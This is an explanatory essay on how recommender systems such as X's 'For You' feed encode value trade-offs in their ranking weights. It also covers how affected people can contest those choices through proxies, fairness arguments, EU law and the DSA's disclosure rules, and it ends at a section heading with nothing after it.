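# Challenging the value trade-offs in recommender systems after deployment

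## What a recommender optimises and where its value choices lie

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large stock and ranks them for a particular person. Social networks use recommenders to fill their feeds, shops to suggest products, and music and video services to choose what plays next. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, give news as an example of why this is useful, since readers cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

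A recommender orders items by giving each one a score, and somebody has to decide what raises that score. This decision sets the *ranking objective*, which is what the recommender maximises, as expressed in its scoring formula, its training targets and the metrics the company uses to decide which changes to launch. The ranking objective determines how much a reply counts relative to a like, or whether a shop places the product a customer is most likely to buy above the one that brings in the most money. Facts about users can inform these choices but cannot settle them, because each is a *value trade-off* that favours one good or one group at the expense of another. The company that runs the service usually makes these trade-offs alone. The people affected have some means of finding out about them, disputing them and getting them changed while the service is running, but those means are uneven,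 and using any of them starts with knowing where in the system the choices are made.

### From a few thousand posts to one screen

The ranking system of X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open to inspection. Most platforms keep theirs confidential, as Li and Gao (2026) observe in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, but X published much of its code in March 2023, released a rebuilt system in January 2026 and added that system's working weights in August 2026.

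When a user opens "For You", X's main feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. The 2023 version collected roughly 1,500 per request, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers, whom it found using data on communities of users and on who interacts with whom. A light statistical model then narrowed the pool to keep the process fast. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, describe this staged design as common across the industry, since someone scrolling a feed can't wait minutes for a result.

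The surviving posts go to a larger neural network, which predicts how likely this user is to reply to each one, repost it, like it, watch its video, open the author's profile, or complain. For a single post, it might predict a 4% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like. A separate step combines these probabilities into one score.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the repository, counts five adjustments that come next in the August 2026 code. Posts whose predicted bad reactions outweigh the good ones drop to the bottom. One post from a little-known author can rise to about fifteenth place. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The last adjustment spreads similar posts apart. Of the few thousand posts gathered, 50 remain. A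 separate visibility system removes some of these or covers them with a warning, so 35 reach the screen. The software then mixes in advertisements and suggested accounts to follow, and can reorder the posts again to keep advertisements away from content that advertisers would object to.

### A forecast and a judgement

The step that makes one number out of many predictions is short enough to write down:

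S = Σ w_k p_k

S is the post's score, and k stands for a kind of reaction. The predicted probability that this user will react in way k is p_k, and the *weight* w_k sets how much that reaction counts. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results to get S.

Li and Gao describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgement by the platform. X's engineers can check the forecasts against their records. For example, if the network gives each of a thousand posts a 4% chance of a reply, and users reply to about forty of them, it forecast well. But the engineers can't establish from any record that a reply ought to count for more than a like.

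Two invented posts illustrate the difference. Post A tends to draw replies, while Post B tends to draw likes and reposts. The weights are those X published in 2023, except that the lower rows use the reply weight's published value in August 2026.

| Reaction | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.04 | 0.540 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
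| Repost | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| **Score in 2023** | | | **0.575** | | **0.395** |
| Reply, new weight | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| **Score with new reply weight** | | | **0.235** | | **0.310** |

A ranks above B in the first case and below it in the second. The order reverses at a reply weight of 7.5. The posts, users and forecasts are the same in both cases, so A's author lost a place to B's only because somebody changed the reply weight.

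Dividing one weight by another shows how much the recommender values one action relative to another. In 2023 one reply was worth 27 likes (13.5 divided by 0.5), and in August 2026 it was worth ten. Older accounts also use the number 27, but there it means that a reply was worth 27 *reposts*, or 54 likes. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* recorded those values at the time, from the first list of weights that Twitter published in 2023. The company soon replaced that list with the one in the table, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* sets out the change parameter by parameter.

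The rate applies to predicted probabilities. In 2023, an increase of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a reply offset a drop of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like. The formula does not add 13.5 to a post's score for each reply it has already received.

The like and repost weights in the example are unchanged in the August 2026 list, which also covers many other reactions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, gives weights of 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, 5 for quoting it or sending it in a private message, and 4 for following its author. The negative weights are −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. The example assumes that A and B have equal chances of all these other reactions. Real posts would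 differ, and the differences could matter a good deal. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.234 points, which is almost all of A's score at the new reply weight.

On 14 August X's developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On those figures, the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds. The note corrected readers of the code who had divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and announced that one report cancels 468 likes.

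According to a code comment reported in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights allow for how common an action is. This correction makes forecast and judgement harder to separate, because part of each weight is a matter of scale. Anyone who disputes a weight should therefore first ask how much the reaction contributes to typical scores. Even after the correction, somebody still has to decide how much a rare complaint should contribute.

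The code adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20, when an original post comes from somebody whom the user follows and who follows the user back. If A and B both came from such mutual followers, A would lead again, by 0.835 to 0.460. So although the reply weight otherwise fell from 13.5 to 5.0, a likely reply to an original post between mutual followers counted for more in August 2026 than in 2023.

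In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that win attention by making people angry. He also wrote that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. Replies had served as a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for something hard to measure, in this case a conversation worth having.

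How good a proxy replies are depends on what one cares about. Li and Gao class replies as slow, effortful reactions and likes as quick ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 46.4% of engagement for tweets linking to credible sources and 33.0% for tweets linking to low-credibility sources. These figures are compatible with Bier's remark, since a person can put effort into a furious reply. But if both are right, a high reply weight may promote both credible sources and angry arguments, and whoever sets the weight has to decide how much angry argument to accept for the sake of promoting credible sources.

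### Choices outside the weights

Weights are easy to argue about because they are numbers in a list, but some choices made earlier or later in the process matter just as much.

The formula can count only the reactions that the network predicts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 formula appeared to ignore how long a user pauses over a post. He welcomed this because people stare at trashy content that they would never share. By August 2026 X was counting the pause, at 0.004 points for each predicted second, so 125 seconds of expected viewing added as much as a like predicted with certainty. The 2023 list gave a weight of 12.0 to what it called a "good" profile click, but the August 2026 list in Foreground Digital (2026), *X published the real rules of reach*,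 gives profile clicks no weight.

The form of the formula is also a choice. In a sum, enough likes can make up for having no replies. Li and Gao argue that this matters more than the weights.

Somebody also has to choose the training targets, the outcomes that the network learns to predict from records of past behaviour, and define what counts as a success. X counts a "quality view" of a video only if the clip lasts at least ten seconds, so six-second clips gain nothing from that part of the score, however much people enjoy them. A network that learns only from clicks has no examples of whether viewers were glad an hour later to have watched something. Narayanan thinks the data shape the outcome more than the algorithm does, so two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

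Stray and colleagues point out that entertaining material may satisfy a user now while informative material does more good later, and that benefits to society often take longer to arrive than benefits to the individual. They add that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes. A recommender that learns from quick reactions such as likes therefore favours short-term benefits over those that take years, such as a better-informed public, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

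Before a company adopts a new formula, it normally runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares the two groups on its launch metrics. According to Zou and Sun, firms judge methods by revenue, engagement and efficiency, and at their scale even a 1% improvement can bring substantial commercial gains. The choice of launch metric therefore affects which weights a company adopts. If an engineer lowers the reply weight to reduce quarrels and users in the test group close the app five minutes earlier, a company that decides launches by time spent will reject the change.

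The design of a filter affects who is harmed by its mistakes. X runs some of its spam detectors at "high recall", a setting that catches as much spam as possible but also more legitimate posts. A post flagged this way can disappear from strangers' feeds and still reach the author's followers, for whom the system skips 26 checks. This protects what people have asked to see, but it also means that an author with few followers loses more from a false alarm than a famous one does.

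When a platform sets a default, it chooses for every user who never opens the settings. X's August code includes an option that would fill a new user's feed almost entirely with posts from accounts they already follow, by cutting the scores of all other posts to a hundred-thousandth of their original value. X leaves this option off, so posts from accounts a new user doesn't follow get only the usual score reduction.

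### The same choice in shops, music and video

Recommenders outside social media also optimise for commercial goals. Zou and Sun divide commercial recommenders into those that aim at transactions and those that aim at consumption. In the first group, shops and travel sites typically maximise the total value of sales. In the second, news, music and video services try to hold people's attention and bring them back, which brings in subscription and advertising income.

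Suppose a shop sells two lamps, one at €20 that a customer has a 10% chance of buying and one at €60 with a 5% chance. If the shop ranks by likelihood of purchase, the €20 lamp comes first. If it ranks by expected revenue, the €60 lamp comes first, at €3.00 against €2.00. Both rankings use the same forecasts, so the shop is choosing between what the customer probably wants and what it earns. The maker of each lamp also has a stake in the order.

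Music recommenders often have to trade off the interests of famous artists against those of obscure ones. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical streaming service that earns more by favouring popular songs, which disadvantages artists who are still looking for an audience. Companies seldom discuss this trade-off openly. The paper cites a rare exception, a page on which Spotify states that it puts listener satisfaction first but acknowledges that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence what it recommends. The page does not specify how large that influence is. Video services usually optimise for watch time, which counts viewing that people later regret the same as viewing they loved.

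### Who has a stake

An *affected party* is anyone whose interests the ranking helps or harms. Most research on recommenders has looked only at the person who receives the recommendations. Burke and colleagues also include the providers of items, such as creators and sellers, and people who depend on those providers, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a singer's recording is played. Other people are affected by what users choose, such as children who have to read the books their teacher picks from a recommender's suggestions. Third parties who never use the system can also have an interest in it. For example, public agencies that guard against discrimination in hiring have an interest in how a job site ranks vacancies. The operator has interests too, but unlike the other parties, it can change the formula.

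A recommender can also harm the people whom posts are about. If post A in the example is a mocking story about a named shopkeeper, the points that the formula awards for likely replies help the story reach more people. The shopkeeper may have no account on X, in which case they can't use the app's settings and measures of user satisfaction won't include their loss.

### What contestation means

*Contestation* here means a challenge to a choice that obliges someone to give reasons for it and can lead to a change in it. Several related things are useful but do not meet this definition.

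X provided transparency when it published its weights. Anyone can now see that a reply counted for 5.0 in August 2026, though gaps in the code remain and X does not have to explain why it chose that figure rather than 3 or 13.5. An audit produces evidence about what a recommender does. Outsiders might show, for instance, that a high reply weight brings more angry posts to the top, but the company could still keep that weight. An appeal asks for a different decision in a single case, such as the removal of a spam label from one author's post. It can succeed completely without changing the detector's settings for the next author. User controls change one person's feed. Somebody who presses "not interested" often enough will probably see fewer posts of that kind, but X's weight of −43.2 does not change and the shopkeeper's position does not improve.

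Any of these can support a contestation, and people who want to challenge a weight will generally need the first two before they can make a case. But none of them includes a duty to answer or the possibility of a changed rule. X's handling of the reply weight came fairly close to contestation, but it happened within the company. X recognised a harm, changed the number and, through Bier, gave a reason in public. By his account, though, the decision was X's own. If X had preferred the extra activity that angry replies bring, publishing the number would not have entitled the people who received those replies to a justification.

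### Why the challenge comes after launch

Many of the important effects of a ranking objective appear only in use, although companies test changes in advance and it would be better to debate the objective before it reaches millions of people. Scores do not translate directly into reach, because what users see affects their behaviour, which in turn affects the predictions. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gave the example of Twitter, which in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on their audience could have been smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run the experiment.

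Effects on people's opinions are even harder to see in a formula. A study of nearly 5,000 X users found that turning on the "For You" feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). None of the published weights concerns politics. The persistence is also relevant to the choice of default, because switching the ranked feed off does not undo its earlier effects.

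Platforms also change the objective itself, adjusting its weights so often that Twitter stored them separately from its code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a reader who follows each release of X's code, traced the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The penalty grew by more than a quarter, but the like weight rose faster over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" therefore equalled 86.4 likes in August but only 78.7 in December. Weights have meaning only in relation to one another, so anyone who followed the "not interested" weight alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

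Some of the changes respond to behaviour that earlier weights encouraged. If replies earn points, some authors will write posts designed to attract them. In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of a post with the reply label. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force. If it is, the value of a reply now also depends on a classifier's prediction of why the author wrote the post. That prediction can be wrong, and using it involves a further choice about whom to disadvantage.

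Recommenders are hard to challenge in practice because gathering evidence takes months, and a platform can change a weight in moments. When the study that Engadget covered in August 2026 found that X's algorithm favoured ragebait, Bier's reply began, "This is no longer true". He may well have been right, but the researchers had studied an earlier version of the feed, so outsiders would have had to start measuring again to test his claim.

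## Grounds for calling a trade-off wrong

Someone who thinks that X gives replies too much weight has to say why the weight is wrong, because the reason determines which evidence is worth spending months to collect. Most complaints rest on one of five grounds. The platform may pursue a different objective from the one it describes, or use a proxy that doesn't track what it is meant to measure. The ranking may breach a legal duty or someone's rights, or it may burden one group unfairly. The people affected may have had no say in the choice. Several of these grounds can apply to the same ranking, and a platform can address one without addressing the others.

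### Naming the objective

A complaint about "the algorithm" is too vague for a platform to answer. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) provides a useful checklist for making such a complaint specific. It uses independent advice as its benchmark and names fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from that benchmark.

| What the platform is after | Objectives |
|---|---|
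| Value now | Earning from other sellers' transactions; selling its own offers; extracting more of what users would be willing to pay; sponsored recommendation; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
| Value later | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users dependent on its ecosystem; preserving its position as a gateway |
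| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Suppose a shop ranks a €60 lamp above a €20 one. It may earn a larger commission on the €60 lamp, own the brand, have taken money from the maker, or want to empty a full warehouse. The customer sees the same screen in all four cases and needs further evidence to tell which explanation is right, but the grounds for complaint depend on the explanation. If the shop belongs to one of the largest "gatekeeper" platforms and the lamp is its own, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which prohibits self-preferencing, may apply. If the maker paid for the position and the shop didn't disclose it, the complaint is mainly about honesty.

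The list also includes public welfare and safety, so departing from independent advice is not wrong in itself. Challengers who have named the objective still need grounds for objecting to it.

### The platform misdescribes its objective

A customer might complain that a shop promises to sort lamps by relevance but moves those with a higher commission up the page. The complaint holds only if the promise is definite enough to be false and the shop ranks by something else. The customer would need a dated copy of the promise and evidence that commission changes the order when the lamps are otherwise alike. This is the least philosophical of the five complaints because it doesn't require agreement on how a shop ought to rank lamps.

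Vague wording helps protect a platform from challenge. Spotify's statement about the cost of content, for instance, would be true however much or little that cost influenced its recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to set out in their terms the "main parameters" of their recommenders and the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not define "parameter". Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* that users might know their clicks count as engagement without knowing what the platform is aiming for or how maximising engagement affects minority views.

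*Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) proposes reading "main parameters" as the main economic or societal goals for which the platform has optimised the system. Listing signals such as likes and watch time would then no longer be enough. Platforms would have to state these goals, and outsiders could test whether the statement is accurate.

Even a proven complaint of this kind may achieve little, because the platform can correct the description and keep the ranking. If the shop adds the words "we favour products that earn us more", it no longer misleads anyone and can keep ranking the lamps in the same order.

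### The proxy does not track what it stands for

All recommenders have to work with proxies, as *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* stresses, so some gap between a signal and the good it stands for is unavoidable. A challenger has to show that the gap is large where it affects the ranking and that the platform could use a better proxy. For example, a user could complain that X rewards angry replies as well as good conversations, even though it could tell the two apart by asking people afterwards.

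The evidence has to compare the signal with a separate measure of what it is meant to track, such as survey answers. Experiments on live feeds have found that people engage with posts they say they would rather not see, but averages across all posts can hide this mismatch. Suppose that for 950 of 1,000 candidate posts, more replies go with more satisfied readers. The other 50 are furious arguments that draw the most replies and that readers regret. A study of all 1,000 could conclude that replies are a fair guide to satisfaction. Yet if the feed ranks by replies alone and has 35 places, furious arguments will fill them all. The challenger should therefore test the signal among the posts that reach the screen.

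A complaint is also more persuasive if it proposes a replacement. Stray and colleagues observe that anyone who tells a platform to stop optimising for engagement must consider what it should optimise for instead. Engineers can test a specific request, such as giving replies less weight on posts similar to ones that readers said they regretted.

Someone who makes this kind of complaint accepts the platform's purpose and criticises only how the platform measures it. The complaint does not apply to a shop that aims to maximise revenue and measures it correctly. Better measurement also cannot settle what a platform should do when it knows exactly what someone wants. For example, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should override a user's stated wish to see dieting videos.

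### The ranking breaches a legal duty or right

Where a law applies, it supplies the standard, so the challenger doesn't have to persuade anyone about values. They have to show that the law binds the platform and that the recommender or its controls fall short of it. The Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom brought such a complaint against Meta, and the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on it on 2 October 2025. According to *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026), Bits of Freedom argued that Facebook and Instagram made it hard to find the feed ranked without a profile of the user. It also argued that users who chose this feed were returned to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between sections, and could not make their choice permanent. A user can document such problems by recording a phone screen. A discrimination claim would need much more evidence,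 since it depends on how the recommender treats comparable people.

Most value trade-offs break no such rule. Naudts and colleagues go through the DSA article by article and find that its ban on manipulative interfaces covers how a platform presents choices to users, but does not stop it from optimising for engagement. The transparency rule gives nobody a right to change or contest the weights. The largest platforms must offer a feed without profiling, but they don't have to make it useful. They must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks that the service as a whole poses to matters such as elections and fundamental rights. However, the DSA mostly lets the platforms judge when a right is at risk, and otherwise they may optimise for whatever they like.

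Platforms can claim this latitude as a right of their own. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. A platform may also compare itself to a newspaper that chooses its front page, and US courts have partly accepted that comparison. Naudts and colleagues agree that business interests count, but they want platforms to reconcile them with other people's rights.

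A platform that defends its ranking as an editorial judgement can hardly also claim that the feed simply reflects what users want, and readers regularly dispute editors' judgements. Business and editorial freedom limit what a state may order, but a choice they protect can still be unfair.

### The burden falls unfairly on one group

Naudts and colleagues describe a news recommender that shows a cultural minority only in stories about violence and crime. A reader who dislikes this can leave, but that doesn't help the minority. Members of the minority could complain that the ranking harms their standing and that no benefit to readers or the publisher justifies the harm.

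Unequal results alone would not prove the challengers' case. A singer may get few plays because few people like the song, and a minority may appear in crime stories because those were the stories journalists wrote. The challengers would need to compare favourable and unfavourable stories of similar quality, check whether other groups get the same treatment, and show what the system would have recommended under a different objective. Naudts and colleagues also cite a complaint of this kind from Human Rights Watch and Access Now, which reported that Meta's policies and practices silenced voices in support of Palestinians on Instagram and Facebook.

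A platform may reply that no ranking is neutral. This is true even of ranking by date. If a user follows ten accounts, nine of which post once a day and one of which posts 21 times, that one account takes up 70% of a feed in date order. In a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz reject the unfiltered list as a benchmark because selecting and ordering are part of the service.

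They also give a formula that shows how much judgement goes into ranking two products. Let v be what a product is worth to the customer, p its price and c the seller's cost of supplying it. The customer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. A recommender could rank by a weighted sum of the two:

score = λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c)

λ is the share of the weight given to the customer's gain. Suppose the €20 lamp is worth €45 to a customer, the €60 lamp is worth €75, and each costs the seller €10.

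| | €20 lamp | €60 lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's gain | €25 | €15 |
| Seller's gain | €10 | €50 |
| Score if only the customer counts (λ = 1) | **25** | 15 |
| Score if both count equally (λ = 0.5) | 17.5 | **32.5** |

The order reverses at λ = 0.8. Because costs are equal here, the formula produces the same order as v − αp, with α = 2 − 1/λ, so choosing λ means deciding how heavily a high price should count against a product. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the price does not count at all (α = 0) and the expensive lamp ranks first, even though equal weights sound even-handed.

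The neutrality objection therefore refutes the demand for a neutral ranking. A critic can still accept that every ranking favours somebody and argue that this one disadvantages a group more than its benefits justify.

Reasonable people will still disagree about how much is too much. Moving the cheaper lamp to the top gives the customer €10 more and the seller €40 less. Some will favour the larger total gain, and others will say that a recommendation should serve the person who receives it. Reuben Binns's article *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) applies to such disagreements the idea of public reason, which requires people who hold power over others to justify it by principles that those others could accept despite their different moral outlooks. This requirement rules out some justifications, though it does not determine a single correct λ. In the news example, "It earns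 us more" gives the minority no reason to put up with appearing only as criminals, but "These stories warn readers of a real danger" is at least a reason that both sides can check against the evidence.

### The people affected had no say

A ranking can be fair and still be objectionable because of how the platform chose it. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that platforms govern people when they determine what information reaches them. Promoting or demoting one post usually matters little, but a platform's decisions together can decisively affect public debate. In Lazar's view, such power needs legitimacy and proper authority even when its holder uses it well, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether it meets both requirements.

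This changes who should receive an explanation. Lazar reads Binns as starting from the rights of the people subject to a decision, whereas Lazar himself argues that the powerful must also explain themselves to the wider political community. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar expects the explanation to cover more than the decision rules. It must also show that the training data are appropriate evidence and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Publishing a list of weights would fall well short of this.

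One ground for calling a trade-off wrong is that the procedure behind it was flawed. Suppose an association of little-known musicians asks a streaming service how it weighed new artists against famous ones. The association could complain that the service did not consult little-known musicians, has no channel for their objections and gave no reasons when they wrote to it. The association would not have to prove that another ranking would have earned its members more.

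Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide regulation. They model this right on due process, the procedural protection that people have against official decisions. Such a right suits decisions about one person, such as a refused loan or a spam label on an author's post. It is harder to apply to a reply weight, which affects millions of people without being a decision about any one of them. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for treating affected groups as rights-holders and recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A group right seems to suit ranking objectives better.

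Staying on a platform is some evidence that users consent to its trade-offs, as platforms may argue, but its strength depends on how easily they can leave. If a hobby forum had a dozen close rivals, people who disliked its ranking could easily move. Someone who leaves a very large platform may lose their contacts and audience, so staying shows only that they prefer the platform as a whole to going without it. Naudts and colleagues call this a take-it-or-leave-it choice and suggest that the need to democratise these platforms arises from the lack of meaningful alternatives. Platforms also use one person's data to profile other people, and that person cannot consent for them.

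The presence of settings does not prove consent either. Stray and colleagues cite research on placebo controls, which can make users more satisfied without improving anything.

### The right to constructive optimization

Naudts, Helberger, Veale and Sax have drafted a legal right that would give affected people a say. They base it on two values from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. *Self-development* means being able to learn and use satisfying skills, and to express oneself where others can listen. *Self-determination* means taking part in deciding one's own actions and the conditions under which one acts. Following Young, they call interference arbitrary when somebody chooses it without considering the interests or opinions of the people affected. They add that the ability to interfere this way limits self-determination even if nobody uses it.

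The right applies to *very large online platforms*, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reworded in plainer language, its provisions are:

1. Platforms must organise the design, operation and evaluation of their recommenders so that they actively promote self-development and self-determination. This applies to people as individuals and as members of social groups, including marginalised and vulnerable people. One aim is that everyone can equally enjoy fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression.
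2. At every stage, from the first idea to evaluation, platforms must give the utmost consideration to the views that individuals and communities send them through easy-to-use channels. If a platform cannot make a change that people want, it must publish fair, reasonable and clear reasons that reflect due consideration for their interests.
3. Platforms must document and publish the choices they make while conceiving, designing and developing a recommender. Users, citizens, civil society organisations, academics and regulators must be able to assess whether it is sufficiently aligned with democratic values.
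4. The platform bears the burden of proving that it has complied.

Under these provisions, X could not ignore a request to lower the reply weight. If it refused, it would have to explain why in public and prove that it had considered the people who receive angry replies. It could not refuse merely because running several recommenders side by side would be inconvenient.

The right is a proposal, and its most ambitious aims would need new legislation. Micklitz and colleagues, who published an earlier draft, described it as more of a legitimate expectation than an enforceable right, and hoped it would guide the interpretation of existing law. One of their draft recitals goes further, treating optimisation solely for metrics that serve the operator as a breach of professional duty, and as an unfair commercial practice if it also distorts consumers' economic behaviour or harms fundamental interests.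 *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), co-written by two of the right's proposers, calls for a new EU consumer law with strong rules against manipulative and addictive design, which it traces to the incentives of engagement-driven business models.

Incentives fall within the right because its authors define a recommender broadly, as a *stack* of technical and organisational layers that produce the ranking together. Micklitz and colleagues list seven layers:

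- the interface that consumers use;
- the tasks that the system performs;
- the engine that optimises, with the data it draws on;
- the interface with other businesses;
- the connectivity infrastructure;
- operations and management;
- the company's dealings with accountability groups, advertisers, users and communities.

*Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), an earlier study by the same four researchers, includes management goals, departmental performance targets, staff performance reviews and hiring practices among the things to regulate alongside code.

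For example, even if X lowered the reply weight after complaints, engineers whose managers judge them by minutes of use would still have a reason to launch other changes that bring angry posts back. A challenger who takes the stack view would therefore ask for a new team target as well as a new weight. The 2024 study acknowledges that this approach is potentially overwhelming. A complaint about all seven layers is little better than a complaint about "the algorithm", so the challenger should say which layer is at fault.

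Companies could also prepare for challenges while they build a system. Alfrink (2024) devotes a chapter of a doctoral thesis at Delft to this idea, called "contestable AI by design". For a recommender, it might mean recording the reason for every change to a weight, so that people can dispute that reason later.

A right to be heard can still leave the platform in control. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) makes a similar criticism of the European Media Freedom Act, which is meant to protect journalism from arbitrary moderation but entrusts critical procedures to the platforms, and so may entrench the power it was supposed to limit. The right to constructive optimization carries a similar risk, since the platform would operate the channels and write the reasons. Placing the burden of proof on the platform helps only if someone with the power to order changes examines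 the proof, and Naudts and colleagues leave enforcement outside the scope of their paper.

### A feed that its users like

In a hypothetical town, users of a local feed say, when asked a day later, that they are glad to have seen what it showed them. Some of the feed's most popular posts mock or accuse named people in the town. One of these people is a shopkeeper who has no account and has lost a third of their customers.

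The company says openly that it shows users the posts they will be happiest to have seen, so it has not misdescribed its objective. Its proxy is also reasonably good, because it surveys users about the satisfaction it wants to increase. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* warns that recommenders help to produce the preferences they measure, so the feed may have taught people to enjoy such posts. That is a reason to trust the survey less, but even a perfect survey of users would leave out the shopkeeper.

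The law may help the shopkeeper if the posts are defamatory, though the first claim would probably be against the people who wrote them. Naudts and colleagues cite a definition of systemic risk that requires harm to individuals on a large scale or to systems essential to society. One shop's losses do not meet that definition, but similar losses in thousands of towns might. Harm to non-users can reach that scale in an election, because everyone has to live with the result. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* cites Poland's last presidential election, in which the margin was 1.8%, to show how much manipulation could matter when engagement-driven feeds reward emotionally charged stories.

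The shopkeeper's best argument about the outcome is that it is unfair for users to get the enjoyment while an outsider bears the loss. The company could answer that 10,000 people each enjoy the feed a little more, and that their combined gains exceed one person's loss. That answer may satisfy someone who judges by total welfare but not someone who thinks each person is owed a justification they could accept, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

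Measurement can show how much a company would lose by preventing a harm. If demoting accusations against private individuals would reduce the share of satisfied users from 80% to 79%, the company would find it hard to defend the harm those accusations cause, even by adding up gains and losses. If the share would fall to 50%, the company would have a serious argument against demoting them. It would also have one if many of the accusations were true, since demoting them all would protect a shop owner who sells spoiled food.

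The complaint about having no say does not depend on any of these figures. The shopkeeper never joined the service, so the company cannot argue that they consented by staying. Naudts and colleagues explicitly extend their right to people who do not use a service, but the shopkeeper would benefit only if people without an account could use the channel for objections. Even then, the company could hear the objection, publish a reasoned refusal and keep its ranking. To get the ranking changed, the shopkeeper would also have to show that the burden is unfair.

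## Reading what platforms disclose: notices, documentation and code

Before collecting any data, people who want to challenge a ranking can read what the platform has published about it. Online platforms in the EU have to explain their recommenders in a public notice. X has published large parts of its recommender code, which is far more detailed than any notice but easy to misread.

### The notice in the terms and conditions

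Article 27 of the DSA governs these notices. Its first paragraph requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change those parameters. Under the second paragraph, the notice must explain why the recommender suggests certain items, including at least the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance.

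The duty to give reasons is the most useful part of the article for a challenger, because a platform that explains why replies matter more than likes is defending a value trade-off. But the article does not require platforms to give numbers, and they have interpreted it differently. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, attribute the variation in the first round of DSA audits to a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

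Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, looked at the notices of Meta and TikTok in late 2024. Meta had published separate explanations for different types of content, such as Reels and Stories, which detailed the signals that influence recommendations. TikTok gave a high-level overview. An Instagram user could learn from Meta's explanations which of their actions affect what they see, but even a detailed list of signals doesn't give their relative weights.

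A short invented notice shows what to look for:

> We show you posts that are relevant to you. We consider what you like, reply to and watch, and who you follow. Replies usually count for more than likes. We may reduce the visibility of low-quality posts.

The purpose in the first sentence is so vague that no evidence could contradict it. The second sentence lists signals but leaves out complaints, so a user can't tell whether muting an author has any effect. The third gives an order of importance but not how much each signal counts or why. That order would have been true of X both before and after the cut in the reply weight that made posts A and B swap places. The last sentence discloses a filter but not who decides what counts as low quality. A challenger could write to the platform about the third sentence, since Article 27(2) requires a reason and the notice gives none.

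The terms and conditions are also a poor place for this information. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) cites research in which users preferred explanations that were visual, interactive and personalised, and that let them control the system directly. Experts need different material, such as the metrics a recommender optimises for and exactly how the company calculates them. The German public broadcaster ZDF has published formal definitions of the key metrics for its streaming service, so publishing such detail is feasible, at least for an organisation that depends less on advertising than a social network does.

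### An audit of X's code

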